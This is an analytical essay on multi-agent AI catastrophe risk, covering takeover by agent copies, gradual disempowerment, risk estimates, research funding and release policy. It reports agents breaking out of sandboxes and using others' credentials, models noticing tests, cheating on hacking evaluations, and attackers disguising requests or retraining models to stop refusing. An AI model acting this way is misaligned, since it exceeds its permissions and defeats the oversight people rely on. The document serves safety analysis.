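Agents can also contribute to a catastrophe by doing what their principals want. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the harms that AI could do to whole societies into six types. Two of these are deliberate attacks, one by criminals and one by states. Many such attacks would not come close to posing an extreme risk, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Critch and Russell's scheme does not explicitly consider the death of everyone.

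For an attack to become catastrophic, a small group must first get capable agents, by downloading open weights, stealing a model or disguising its requests to an AI company. The agents must then do work that used to need a large skilled staff. The attack must kill on a vast scale or give the attackers lasting power, and defenders must fail to contain it. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the hackers who used Claude for espionage showed that the early steps are already realistic.

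Replacing the staff saves money, but it also removes a safeguard, because employees can refuse to take part or go to the police. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot involving 40 people stays secret only 13% of the time, while one involving three stays secret 86% of the time. Agents might also refuse or report the plot, but attackers can disguise the work, as those hackers did, or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

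Getting from skilled work on a computer to mass death is the hardest part. To use a biological weapon, someone has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and spread it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape human control, would put the main defences at these stages. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker has AI. If those controls failed, containing the attack could be very difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that even if friendly AI systems designed a vaccine quickly, testing and manufacturing it would take months or years.

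Having many agents helps a lot in searching for software flaws but much less in a laboratory, where adding agents doesn't make cells grow faster. So the number of agents matters least for biological attacks, the kind most likely to cause mass death. An attack on the power and water supplies of many cities at once might also cause mass death, and having many agents could help more there, since the attack would need both skill and a great deal of simultaneous work.

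The number of agents would matter more in a seizure of power. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that a few powerful actors could use AI for automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. A ruler normally needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers, and regimes can fall when these people stop obeying. A very large workforce of obedient agents might free the ruler from this dependence in a way that one brilliant adviser would not, at least once some of the agents could control weapons and robots. The result could be a lasting loss of control over society for everyone else.

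### Losing control gradually

The third route is through dangerous social conditions, which can arise without a rebellion or an attacker. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence. The conditions they listed included unsafe races to develop AI, the displacement of people from the economy, and "human enfeeblement", in which people come to rely on machines and lose their own abilities. They also questioned whether it was enough to study how one person can safely delegate work to one AI system.

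Critch and Russell turned the economic part into a story called "The Production Web". Companies adopt software that helps managers, then find that it can do the managers' jobs. Companies that keep human workers fail because they cannot match their competitors' prices. Automated mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with one another. At first most people are better off, because goods are cheap and severance payments are generous. But the boards gradually lose track of what their companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

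Critch and Russell's own analysis of the story has four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Competition pushes companies to hand control to AI, and to deal with other automated companies because they respond faster.
3. People fail to agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. The automated companies no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect them.

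Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why losing that need would matter. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies serve people largely because people do the work and buy the products. Governments similarly depend on citizens for taxes. Elections, strikes and boycotts give people some direct control, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people's interests in large part because they depend on people in these ways. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens.

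A small calculation shows how competition could produce this result without anyone choosing it. Suppose automated companies start with 5% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while companies that keep people in charge grow by 3%. After t years, the ratio of automated to human-led business is

(0.05/0.95) × (1.10/1.03)^t

which reaches 1, an even split, after about 45 years. If the automated companies grew by 40% a year instead, it would take less than ten. In both cases the human-led companies are still growing, so their owners might not notice a problem. But the result depends entirely on the difference in growth rates, and a tax or a rule that removed the difference would stop the shift.

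The argument is therefore weakest where it assumes that people will fail to agree on such a rule. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for a long time, as owners of companies or through government payments, even as they lost influence over the economy. People would become unable to afford food only if voters and owners lost their legal powers, or left them unused, while the danger grew. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these powers would weaken together. Automated companies could spend their growing wealth on political influence and shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them even wealthier.

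There is some historical evidence for both sides. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. They also cite the stock market crash of May 2010, for which no one in particular was responsible. But Narayanan and Kapoor use the same crash as an example of regulation that worked, because it led to new rules, including circuit breakers that halt trading. People could agree on those rules because the crash was sudden and obvious, while a slow loss of influence might never include such an event.

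*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. A long pause, caused by a war or a chip shortage, for example, would give governments time to react but would not necessarily reverse the changes already made.

This route requires more than one agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a multi-agent risk because it comes from the spread of AI through society rather than from a single system or event. But the agents need not form large teams, or even be in contact with most of the others. If a million companies each gave one capable agent control of their business, the result could be the same, so limiting team size would do little to prevent it.

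### Putting numbers on a chain

People often estimate the chance of a catastrophe by giving each step a probability and multiplying. Suppose someone gives the four steps of a takeover by copies the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. These are invented figures, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.009

or 0.9%. If each figure were twice as high, the result would be 14%, and if each were half as high, it would be about 0.06%. Two people who differ by a factor of four on every step therefore differ by a factor of 256 on the outcome. Real disagreements are about this large. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. They need not disagree wildly about any one step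 to end up so far apart.

Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if someone estimates each step as though it were independent of the others, because the steps share causes. If AI turns out to be hard to control, agents are more likely to develop harmful aims, and people are also more likely to miss them and fail to stop them. In the table below, the two possible worlds are equally likely, and each step has the same average probability as before.

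| Step | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies pursue a harmful aim | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| They cooperate and hide it | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| They gain outside resources | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| They resist human efforts to stop them | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| All four steps | 0.0005% | 10.3% | 5.2% |

The true risk in this example is 5.2%, nearly six times the product of the averages in the last column. Dependence can also lower the risk. An early failure may frighten people into better precautions, as the July incident did at OpenAI, and so make the later steps less likely.

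The 5.2% describes neither world well. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but also warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude. A few very bad possibilities can raise the average far above the risk in most of the others.

Nobody can yet measure the probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or a precise model, which poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, and they conclude that governments should not rely on such figures. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that an estimate based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably be very low,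 but would cover only current systems. Experiments can show how often agents collude in a particular test, but they reveal much less about the most important step, which is whether people could regain control from a group of agents far more capable than any that exists.

Lohn proposes reporting ignorance separately. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which he calls Belief, and could be as high as four in six, which he calls Plausibility. Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean very different things. One may have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. The other may have almost no evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, and consider catastrophe almost entirely plausible. More research could change the second expert's estimate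 greatly but the first's hardly at all.

The multiplication still helps locate disagreements, because someone who thinks 0.9% is too high has to say which step is less likely and why. The period the figure covers also matters, since a 0.9% risk every year compounds to about 24% over 30 years. Even a one-time 0.9% chance of permanently losing control would be serious, although a society deciding how much to slow down would also have to count the benefits it delayed.

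### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity, and about as slow to change the world. A new ability has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate most of today's agents, but the argument that adoption takes time does not depend on them. Adoption is slower still in safety-critical work such as medicine.

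Slow adoption would give governments more time to notice a gradual loss of control, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on fast adoption. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first may later speed up, so a slow start does not make AI a normal technology.

In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers are not held back by slow organisational adoption. They rely instead on better defences, and on AI helping defenders find flaws before attackers do. Takeover by copies could begin even before a product exists. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) states that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The July incident is hard to reconcile with that, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

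Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument about safety is separate from their argument about speed. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change the world around it). They expect capability to keep growing, but think people can stop it from turning into power. An operator can give an agent only the permissions its task needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. Organisations also test a system in minor roles before they trust it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, an organisation would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can keep control even of AI whose aims are not fully aligned with human aims, and that this is not especially hard.

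This is a good answer to the claim that a very intelligent system would inevitably take over, because it points to electricity, chips and legal authority, where people have the advantage. It is less convincing about groups of agents that acquire permissions nobody gave them, as the July agents did when they used other people's login credentials. An operator may give each agent very little power and still misjudge how much power the group can gather.

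It is also unclear whether operators will keep the limits in place. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that closely supervise their AI to lose to companies that do not. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can end a race to cut corners. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and eventually gave up. They concede that social media went differently, partly because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than car crashes are. A gradual loss of human influence would look more like the harms of social media. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where rival states may have the strongest reasons to hand decisions to faster machines.

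The sceptics are closer to the cautious view on multi-agent systems than their general position suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against "AI organizations", complex multi-agent systems that a developer controls and runs in parallel with ordinary organisations. They would rather see agents join existing organisations, because a separate AI organisation accumulates the autonomy and resources that could make AI dangerous. Unlike many cautious researchers, they want to reduce the risk by making powerful AI widely available, so that no single developer controls it.

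In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that outsiders should audit developers.

Other critics object to the attention that extreme risks receive. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that this attention distracts from observable harms, and that governments should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press more important than the risk of takeover, if AI develops as they expect. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reply that society does not have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because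 they often have similar causes and solutions. They also cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

Whether attention to one harm displaces attention to the other depends on the policy. A law requiring companies to report their agents' failures would help both people whom an agent had wrongly denied a loan and researchers looking for early signs of a takeover. A ban on open weights might make a catastrophic attack less likely, but it would also strengthen the few companies that already dominate AI, whose dominance is one of the present harms that worry the critics most.

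## How caution works in research funding

Research grants raise a similar difficulty, because one project can make agents both safer and more dangerous. A funder must decide before anyone has built the system, when changing course is easy but nobody knows much about where the work will lead. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Macroscopic Ventures backed with $15 million, has published its approach to this problem in some detail.

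### Differential progress

The foundation aims for differential progress, which means advancing protective or cooperative abilities faster than dual-use ones, which people can also use for harm. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this policy in a 2022 seminar in the foundation's series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. They said that some of the skills most important to cooperation are dangerously dual-use.

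One such skill is understanding other agents. Suppose a seller's agent works out that a buyer would pay up to $100 for something the seller values at $60. The agent can use that knowledge to propose $80, which suits both sides, or to falsely claim that someone else has offered $99.

Another is the ability to make binding commitments. Suppose a trade would be worth 5 to each of two agents, but each fears that the other will cheat. If both can bind themselves to deliver, they can trade and gain 10 in total. Now suppose one agent can destroy data worth 10 to the other, but would lose 2 by doing so. Without binding commitments, this threat is not credible, because the first agent would gain nothing by carrying it out. If that agent can bind itself to destroy the data unless it receives 6, the victim does better to pay. The payment only moves value from one agent to the other, and if the victim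 refuses, they lose 12 in total.

So the funder asks whether a project would help more with promises or with threats. A device that binds an agent to anything it declares helps with both. A device that takes effect only when both sides sign still makes the trade possible, but the victim of a threat has no reason to sign. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) describes a political version, in which some US states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same commitment.

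*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives other examples of advances that may favour honest communication over deception: trusted mediators, reputation systems, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. Being able to check agents' statements helps the honest ones and usually hurts those that lie.

None of these is entirely safe. Dafoe and colleagues point out that criminals use reputation systems on the dark web to cooperate at everyone else's expense. They also warn that cooperation often depends on coercion, such as punishing members who cheat. A funder that refused all work on punishment would therefore give up some cooperation too.

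A project can qualify as differential progress even if it helps attackers a little, as long as it helps defenders more. Suppose attackers will acquire some ability in 24 months and defenders will be able to stop it in 30, which leaves six months of exposure. A project that brings the defence forward by five months and the attack by two reduces the exposure to three months. A project that brings both forward by four months still leaves six months of exposure, but the exposure starts sooner, so governments and companies have less time to prepare.

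### The foundation's tests

The foundation judges proposals by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance means how much the work would help advanced AI systems cooperate for everyone's benefit over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. Tractability means how likely the work is to make progress.

Neglectedness means that the work would probably not happen soon without the foundation's money. By the usual academic standard, several groups racing to solve a problem may show that researchers care about it, but the foundation treats this as a reason to spend elsewhere. In *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, since that can usually attract other money.

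Applicants for the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* have to consider whether their research could contribute to more dangerous systems, and whether they can reduce that risk. *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* has a stricter rule for research on how agents can influence one another's behaviour through rewards and learning. The foundation will not fund such a project if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit.

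### Three proposals

The following proposals are fictional, and the verdicts are the author's own application of the published criteria. The foundation's reviewers might decide differently.

**A method that makes any team of agents coordinate better on any task.** The verdict is to reject this proposal. It looks tractable, since Zarov and colleagues have already improved a team's results by training its members together, but it does badly on every other criterion. The method would help a team that breaks into hospital networks as much as a team that proves theorems, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to develop it themselves. The foundation also thinks that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, and its guidelines on incentives rule out work in which agents share rewards. Adding a chapter on safety would not make the proposal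 eligible for the foundation's $10 million joint call of 2026, which excludes capability work however the applicant frames it, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

However, the foundation has funded a fairly similar project. Its list of grants from July 2025 includes $150,974 for a New York University project called "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", which aims to help an agent learn the norms and preferences of unfamiliar partners after little contact. Unlike the fictional project, it tests the agent in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players have their own goals. The researcher measures whether the agent can form stable coalitions that leave their members well off, and whether others can exploit it. Those measures favour beneficial cooperation, but an agent that quickly learns to fit in with strangers could also fit in with a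 group like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Researchers could build a testbed to measure how errors spread between agents. They might give one agent a false figure and count how many others act on it after each round of messages, varying the number of agents, the mix of models and which agents talk to each other. This work would fit *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, in which the foundation asks for research into failures that many agents share and into which networks are fragile. A company can test its own agents, but it has less reason to build a shared test for agents from many organisations.

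The main worry about the testbed is tractability, because the foundation expects it to be hard to learn anything in this area that will still apply to large systems of advanced agents. The 2026 call also excludes toy systems. The testbed would carry some risk, since an attacker could learn where to plant a false claim, and a developer could use the results to build more reliable teams of agents for any purpose. But a network's operators can use the findings to change its connections or add checks, and an attacker usually cannot prevent this. The testbed is therefore worth funding, provided that it uses capable current models with realistic tools and includes agents with different principals.

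**Coordination of self-driving cars.** This is the safest of the three proposals, because a method for merging traffic is of little use to hackers or price-fixers. It could also save lives. But the foundation names coordination between autonomous vehicles as the kind of narrow application that interests it less than work with very large-scale effects, and car makers have good reason to pay for it themselves. The foundation should reject it and leave it to the car industry or a transport ministry.

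The cautious view would support only one of the two refusals. People who worry about general-purpose, scalable systems have no reason to oppose work on self-driving cars, and could be glad if someone else funded it.

### How the programmes differ

The foundation's 2025 programme covered eight areas, according to *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a Caltech notice to the university's researchers. The two high-priority areas were measuring agents' capabilities and measuring their propensities, or what they tend to do. For example, an agent may be very good at making threats but never make one. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the foundation warns against treating pure altruism as the goal, because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates and is easy to exploit.

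Until then, the foundation's grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. Projects could last up to two years.

The joint call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA is larger. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced it in June, with Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a fifth backer. Single projects can receive up to $1 million, so the money could run out after ten of the largest. The call has four areas:

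- testbeds: realistic, repeatable environments in which researchers can study many agents over long periods;
- the science of agent networks: how abilities and failures emerge in groups, and how to detect dangerous ones;
- agent infrastructure: testing and strengthening the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments;
- oversight and control: detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to particular agents, and intervening.

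In its call, Schmidt Sciences describes testbeds as the first bottleneck, because without them researchers cannot easily evaluate or compare work in the other areas. It also favours commitments that bind each side only if the other is bound too, like the two-signature device above.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the call replaces the neglectedness test with one of "philanthropic fit". Applicants have to point to a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

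This may be why the call excludes solutions that rely on one principal controlling all the agents, such as the safety lead in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. But the July incident happened under one principal, OpenAI, despite the company's commercial interest in preventing it. The call also leaves out technical work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, so it does little to reduce the danger that a few people with many agents could seize control of a society.

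The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, puts much more weight on openness. Its 2026 call, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and requires recipients to make their code, data and outputs open source. Foresight acknowledges that systems that make cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier. But it treats open code as part of making these systems safe, because it thinks concentrating oversight in one institution or model is risky and wants agents and people to be able to check one another without a central authority.

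Foresight has also been more willing to fund work with two purposes. Its earlier *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security lists a past grant for game environments meant "to enable both safety and capabilities research" on cooperation and conflict. Under the joint call, reviewers would have to decide whether such a project contributed mainly to safety or to performance.

A funder can also follow different rules in different programmes. Schmidt Sciences has a separate pilot programme that will fund foundational research on how agents communicate and coordinate, and build an open-source platform for testing them. Its stated goal is to observe and measure how agents behave, but a better understanding of coordination could also help people build stronger teams of agents.

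Governments and companies partly agree on what research to fund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. Two of its priorities directly concern groups of agents. One is multi-agent red-teaming, in which testers attack a group of cooperating agents to find weaknesses. The other is monitoring groups of agents after release so that defenders can detect and shut down coordinated misuse.

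A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles, but notes that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. The consensus covers general-purpose AI but not narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Casper and Mindermann say that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety work, and call for more public and private money for safety research. Their demand is weaker than that of the cautious view, since a government could double its safety budget without refusing any grants for more capable agents.

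### Safety research that makes teams stronger

The criteria depend on reviewers being able to tell safety research from capability research, but people can also use safety research to build better teams of agents. A team that spreads fewer errors can take on longer jobs, whether designing a drug or attacking a power grid.

Research on cooperation has the same problem. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde, one of the foundation's PhD fellows, introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that help language-model agents cooperate when each could gain by not cooperating. A mechanism that helps agents preserve a shared fishery could also help sellers' agents keep prices high, because in both cases each agent has to give up a gain now to benefit in later rounds.

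Tests of dangerous abilities may be the hardest case. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes its evaluation as the first to treat coercion between agents as a separate ability. In its test environments, agents depend on one another to get work done, so one agent can harm another agent or a human and threaten further harm. The foundation has funded work at Uppsala University on measuring coercive abilities in AI. But a score that measures how well an agent coerces others can also be used as a reward to train an agent to coerce more effectively.

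The best reply is that developers cannot prevent coercion they cannot detect. Someone who wanted to train coercive agents could also build their own environment, while a developer without that aim might never think to look for the problem. This justifies building the test, but not necessarily publishing all of it.

Researchers can also design a measure that rewards the beneficial use of an ability. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation says it is particularly likely to fund measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. A test could, for instance, score how much both sides gain from an agent's prediction of its partner, rather than how accurate the prediction is. In the earlier example, proposing a price of $80 would then score better than lying about a rival offer. Training an agent on this score would at least not reward deception.

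### Effects that are hard to foresee

Reviewers may also guess wrong, and the foundation accepts that scientific progress is often hard to predict. Clifton and Martin said in 2022 that a funder can't know whether it is making differential progress without rigorously defining and measuring it, and they described their own work on this as early-stage. In 2025 the foundation was still asking for research on how far differential development of cooperative abilities is possible.

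Reviewers do not have to be right every time to do some good. Suppose that, of 100 proposals, half would shorten the period of exposure to some attack by one month each, and the other half would lengthen it by three months each. Funders who chose 50 at random would on average fund 25 of each kind and lengthen the exposure by 50 months in total. Reviewers who judged 70% of proposals correctly would fund 35 good ones and 15 bad ones, which gives

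35 × 1 − 15 × 3 = −10

The reviewers do much better than chance, but the exposure still grows by ten months, so funding nothing would have been better. With these figures, reviewers must be right more than 75% of the time to do any good. If a bad project did only as much harm as a good one did good, any accuracy above 50% would be enough.

Real effects will not add up this neatly, but the example shows why the size of reviewers' worst mistakes matters as much as how often they make mistakes. A funder that doubts its own judgement has good reason to reject proposals that could do serious harm, even if most of them would turn out well.

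A funder can also spread its decisions over the life of a project. Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects through a series of one-year awards, and Foresight may pay for larger projects in stages. Both make later payments depend on progress. A cautious funder could use the same arrangement to check for new dangers each year, and stop paying if a testbed proves more useful for training harmful agents than for catching them. This would help only with dangers that appear while the project is running.

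### Small grants and large companies

The sums involved support the objection that caution in funding is futile. According to Casper and Mindermann, AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The $10 million joint call is 0.01% of even $100 billion. The British government's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, had raised £27 million when the AI Security Institute announced its first 60 grants.

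Other funders may want the work that a cautious funder refuses. NJIT's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* describes a defence-oriented research programme that aims to develop teams of AI agents that can organise themselves during long missions. The programme does consider safety, since its goals include keeping the agents predictable and under control, but it intends the teams to handle complex problems ranging from natural disasters to future conflicts.

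If someone else would do the work anyway, though, the grant achieves as little as the refusal. Let b be the benefit of a project, d the danger it adds, and q the chance that others would soon do the same work without the grant. The expected value of the grant is roughly

(1 − q)(b − d)

Suppose the work's benefit, b, is 10 and its danger, d, is 4. If nobody else would do the work, the grant is worth 6. If the chance that someone else would do it anyway, q, is 0.9, the grant is worth only 0.6. The danger it adds falls from 4 to 0.4, but the benefit it adds falls from 10 to 1, and the grant costs the same. The funder would do better to pay for a testbed that nobody else will build. Refusing the grant therefore makes sense even when it slows nobody down, because it frees money for neglected work.

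The foundation also hopes to influence a field while it is young. In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post for beginners, one of its staff concedes that the abilities needed for cooperation are the same ones needed for deception, manipulation and extortion. The staff member argues that others are developing these abilities anyway, so the field should study them and try to steer their development.

Small grants can have a large effect on academic research. The Cooperative AI Foundation records that a grant of $134,175 paid for a 2023 contest to test how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams, at a cost of about $1,150 per team. Researchers who want to win a contest have to work on what it measures, and may keep using the same test afterwards. The foundation also gave $500,000 to help set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and £166,370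 to help one at Oxford hire its first postdoctoral researcher. Students who train at these laboratories will presumably take some of the methods with them. Differential progress is already being taught in BlueDot Impact's online course on cooperative AI, where it is the subject of *Unit 6*.

Small grants can also have some influence over technical standards if they are made early enough. Once many companies have adopted a way for agents to communicate, it is difficult to replace because each company needs to stay compatible with the others. Schmidt Sciences warns that new standards for agents tend to put usefulness ahead of security. It also considers the most widespread standards so entrenched that the joint call focuses on testing and strengthening them instead of building replacements. A funder that had acted a few years earlier might have had more options.

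This influence is strongest over academics, who need grants, and weakest over the companies that run the largest groups of agents. The foundation has some contact with those companies through its trustees, who include researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and through an adviser who works at OpenAI. But a company can know about a safer method and still not use it. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable when they don't.

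## How caution works in release

Research funders have little influence over the companies that run the largest groups of agents. Those companies decide for themselves how cautious to be when they release something, and governments can also intervene then. How much either can do depends on what the company releases, because it can withdraw some things but not others.

### Four kinds of release

| What the developer releases | Who can copy it | Can the developer withdraw it? | What restraint achieves |
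|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who downloads them | No | A lot before release, very little afterwards |
| Hosted access to a model | Nobody, though users can train other models on its answers | Yes | Filters, monitoring and closed accounts for as long as access lasts |
| A hosted service that runs many agents | Nobody, though others can build a similar service | Yes | Caps on group size, and one switch that stops every agent |
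| Coordination code or protocols | Anyone | No | Little, once a capable model is available |

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Those people can retrain the model not to refuse requests. The main limit on how many agents they can run together is the computing power they can get, which matters for a group of thousands but hardly at all for a group of ten.

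With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can withdraw the model completely. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with a model, which may include training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Business Today reports that Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards against distillation.

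Hosted access also lets a provider look for harm that no single request reveals. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a monitoring system that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. It searches for patterns across many requests, because attackers who targeted roughly 50 organisations had divided their work among several agents. When the system flags something, the customer's own security team reads the transcripts and reports back, while Anthropic sees only summary data. This protects customers' secrets and should help a company catch its own rogue agents, but it would help much less if the customer were the attacker.

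A company that hosts the whole group of agents has even more control. It can see which agents exchange messages, limit how many run, and stop them all at once, as the operator of the ten agents with a shared task list needed to do. But users have little reason to accept such limits if they can use the same model without them. When Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code, Osmani wrote for readers already running teams with other tools, such as Conductor and Gas Town.

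### The weakness of restraining coordination code

Coordination code is the software that starts agents, gives them tasks and passes messages between them. Its capability comes mostly from the model the agents run on. The documentation for Swarms, a toolkit for building teams of agents, says users can switch to Fable 5 by changing one line. A published coordination program can therefore become more capable when a better model comes out, even if its author doesn't update it.

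Suppose a programmer with an AI assistant could rebuild a coordination program in two weeks, while a rival company would need eight months to train a model as good as the one the program uses. Withholding the model could then delay others by eight months, compared with two weeks at most for withholding the program.

Capable agents may not need the program at all. The July agents organised themselves through a server meant for supplying software. Their example also inspired researchers to set up their own swarm by September, to find out what such agents would do if someone deliberately gave them a worthwhile problem (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).

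Zarov and colleagues found that training a model to work in a team can greatly improve the team. That skill is in the model's weights, so a developer can withhold it by withholding the weights. Protocols also deserve attention, because many organisations have to use the same ones. Secrecy would defeat their purpose, but their designers can build in ways for agents to prove whom they work for.

### Testing groups before release

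Developers' published safety tests concentrate on single models. For example, the standard safety evaluations in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 examine how the model handles harmful and harmless requests, one at a time and over longer conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. The company wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. That would be an improvement, but Shen and colleagues have a different complaint, that most research looks only at individual models.

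Some single-model tests are relevant to groups. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them unsolvable from inside the sandbox, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep a model isolated). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This change is valuable because the July attack began with agents looking for a way around an impossible task. But a model that rarely breaks out when alone might do so more often after reading a message from an agent that has already broken out.

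A test of a group of agents would give the same task to one agent and to several, as Shen and colleagues did, and then repeat it with larger groups. It should include an operator who tries to stop the group partway through, and a place where agents can leave notes for one another. Developers could start from MAMUBench, a public benchmark in which Paliskara and colleagues released three of their four settings.

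Large groups are very expensive to test properly. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in less than 1% of runs, a tester needs enough clean runs, n, that

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

which means 299 of them. For one agent on a one-hour task, that is about 300 hours of work. For a project like Fable 5.2's operating system, with 1,000 agents working for eight days, it is about 2.4 million agent-days. No developer will do this, so developers will have to test small groups and extrapolate.

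Tests on small groups of agents may not predict how large groups behave. When Anthropic had agents build a computer game, the share of proposed changes that two of its older models got accepted fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80. A tester who stopped at 10 would have missed the problem. Anthropic also says it is very uncertain how agents will interact at scale. Unlike a developer that publishes its weights, one that hosts the group can sell only what it has tested, for example by capping groups at 50 agents until it has tried 100.

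Agents may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic told customers that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The problem could be worse in groups, because one agent that recognises a test can tell the others. In July the AI Security Institute also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

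### Staged release

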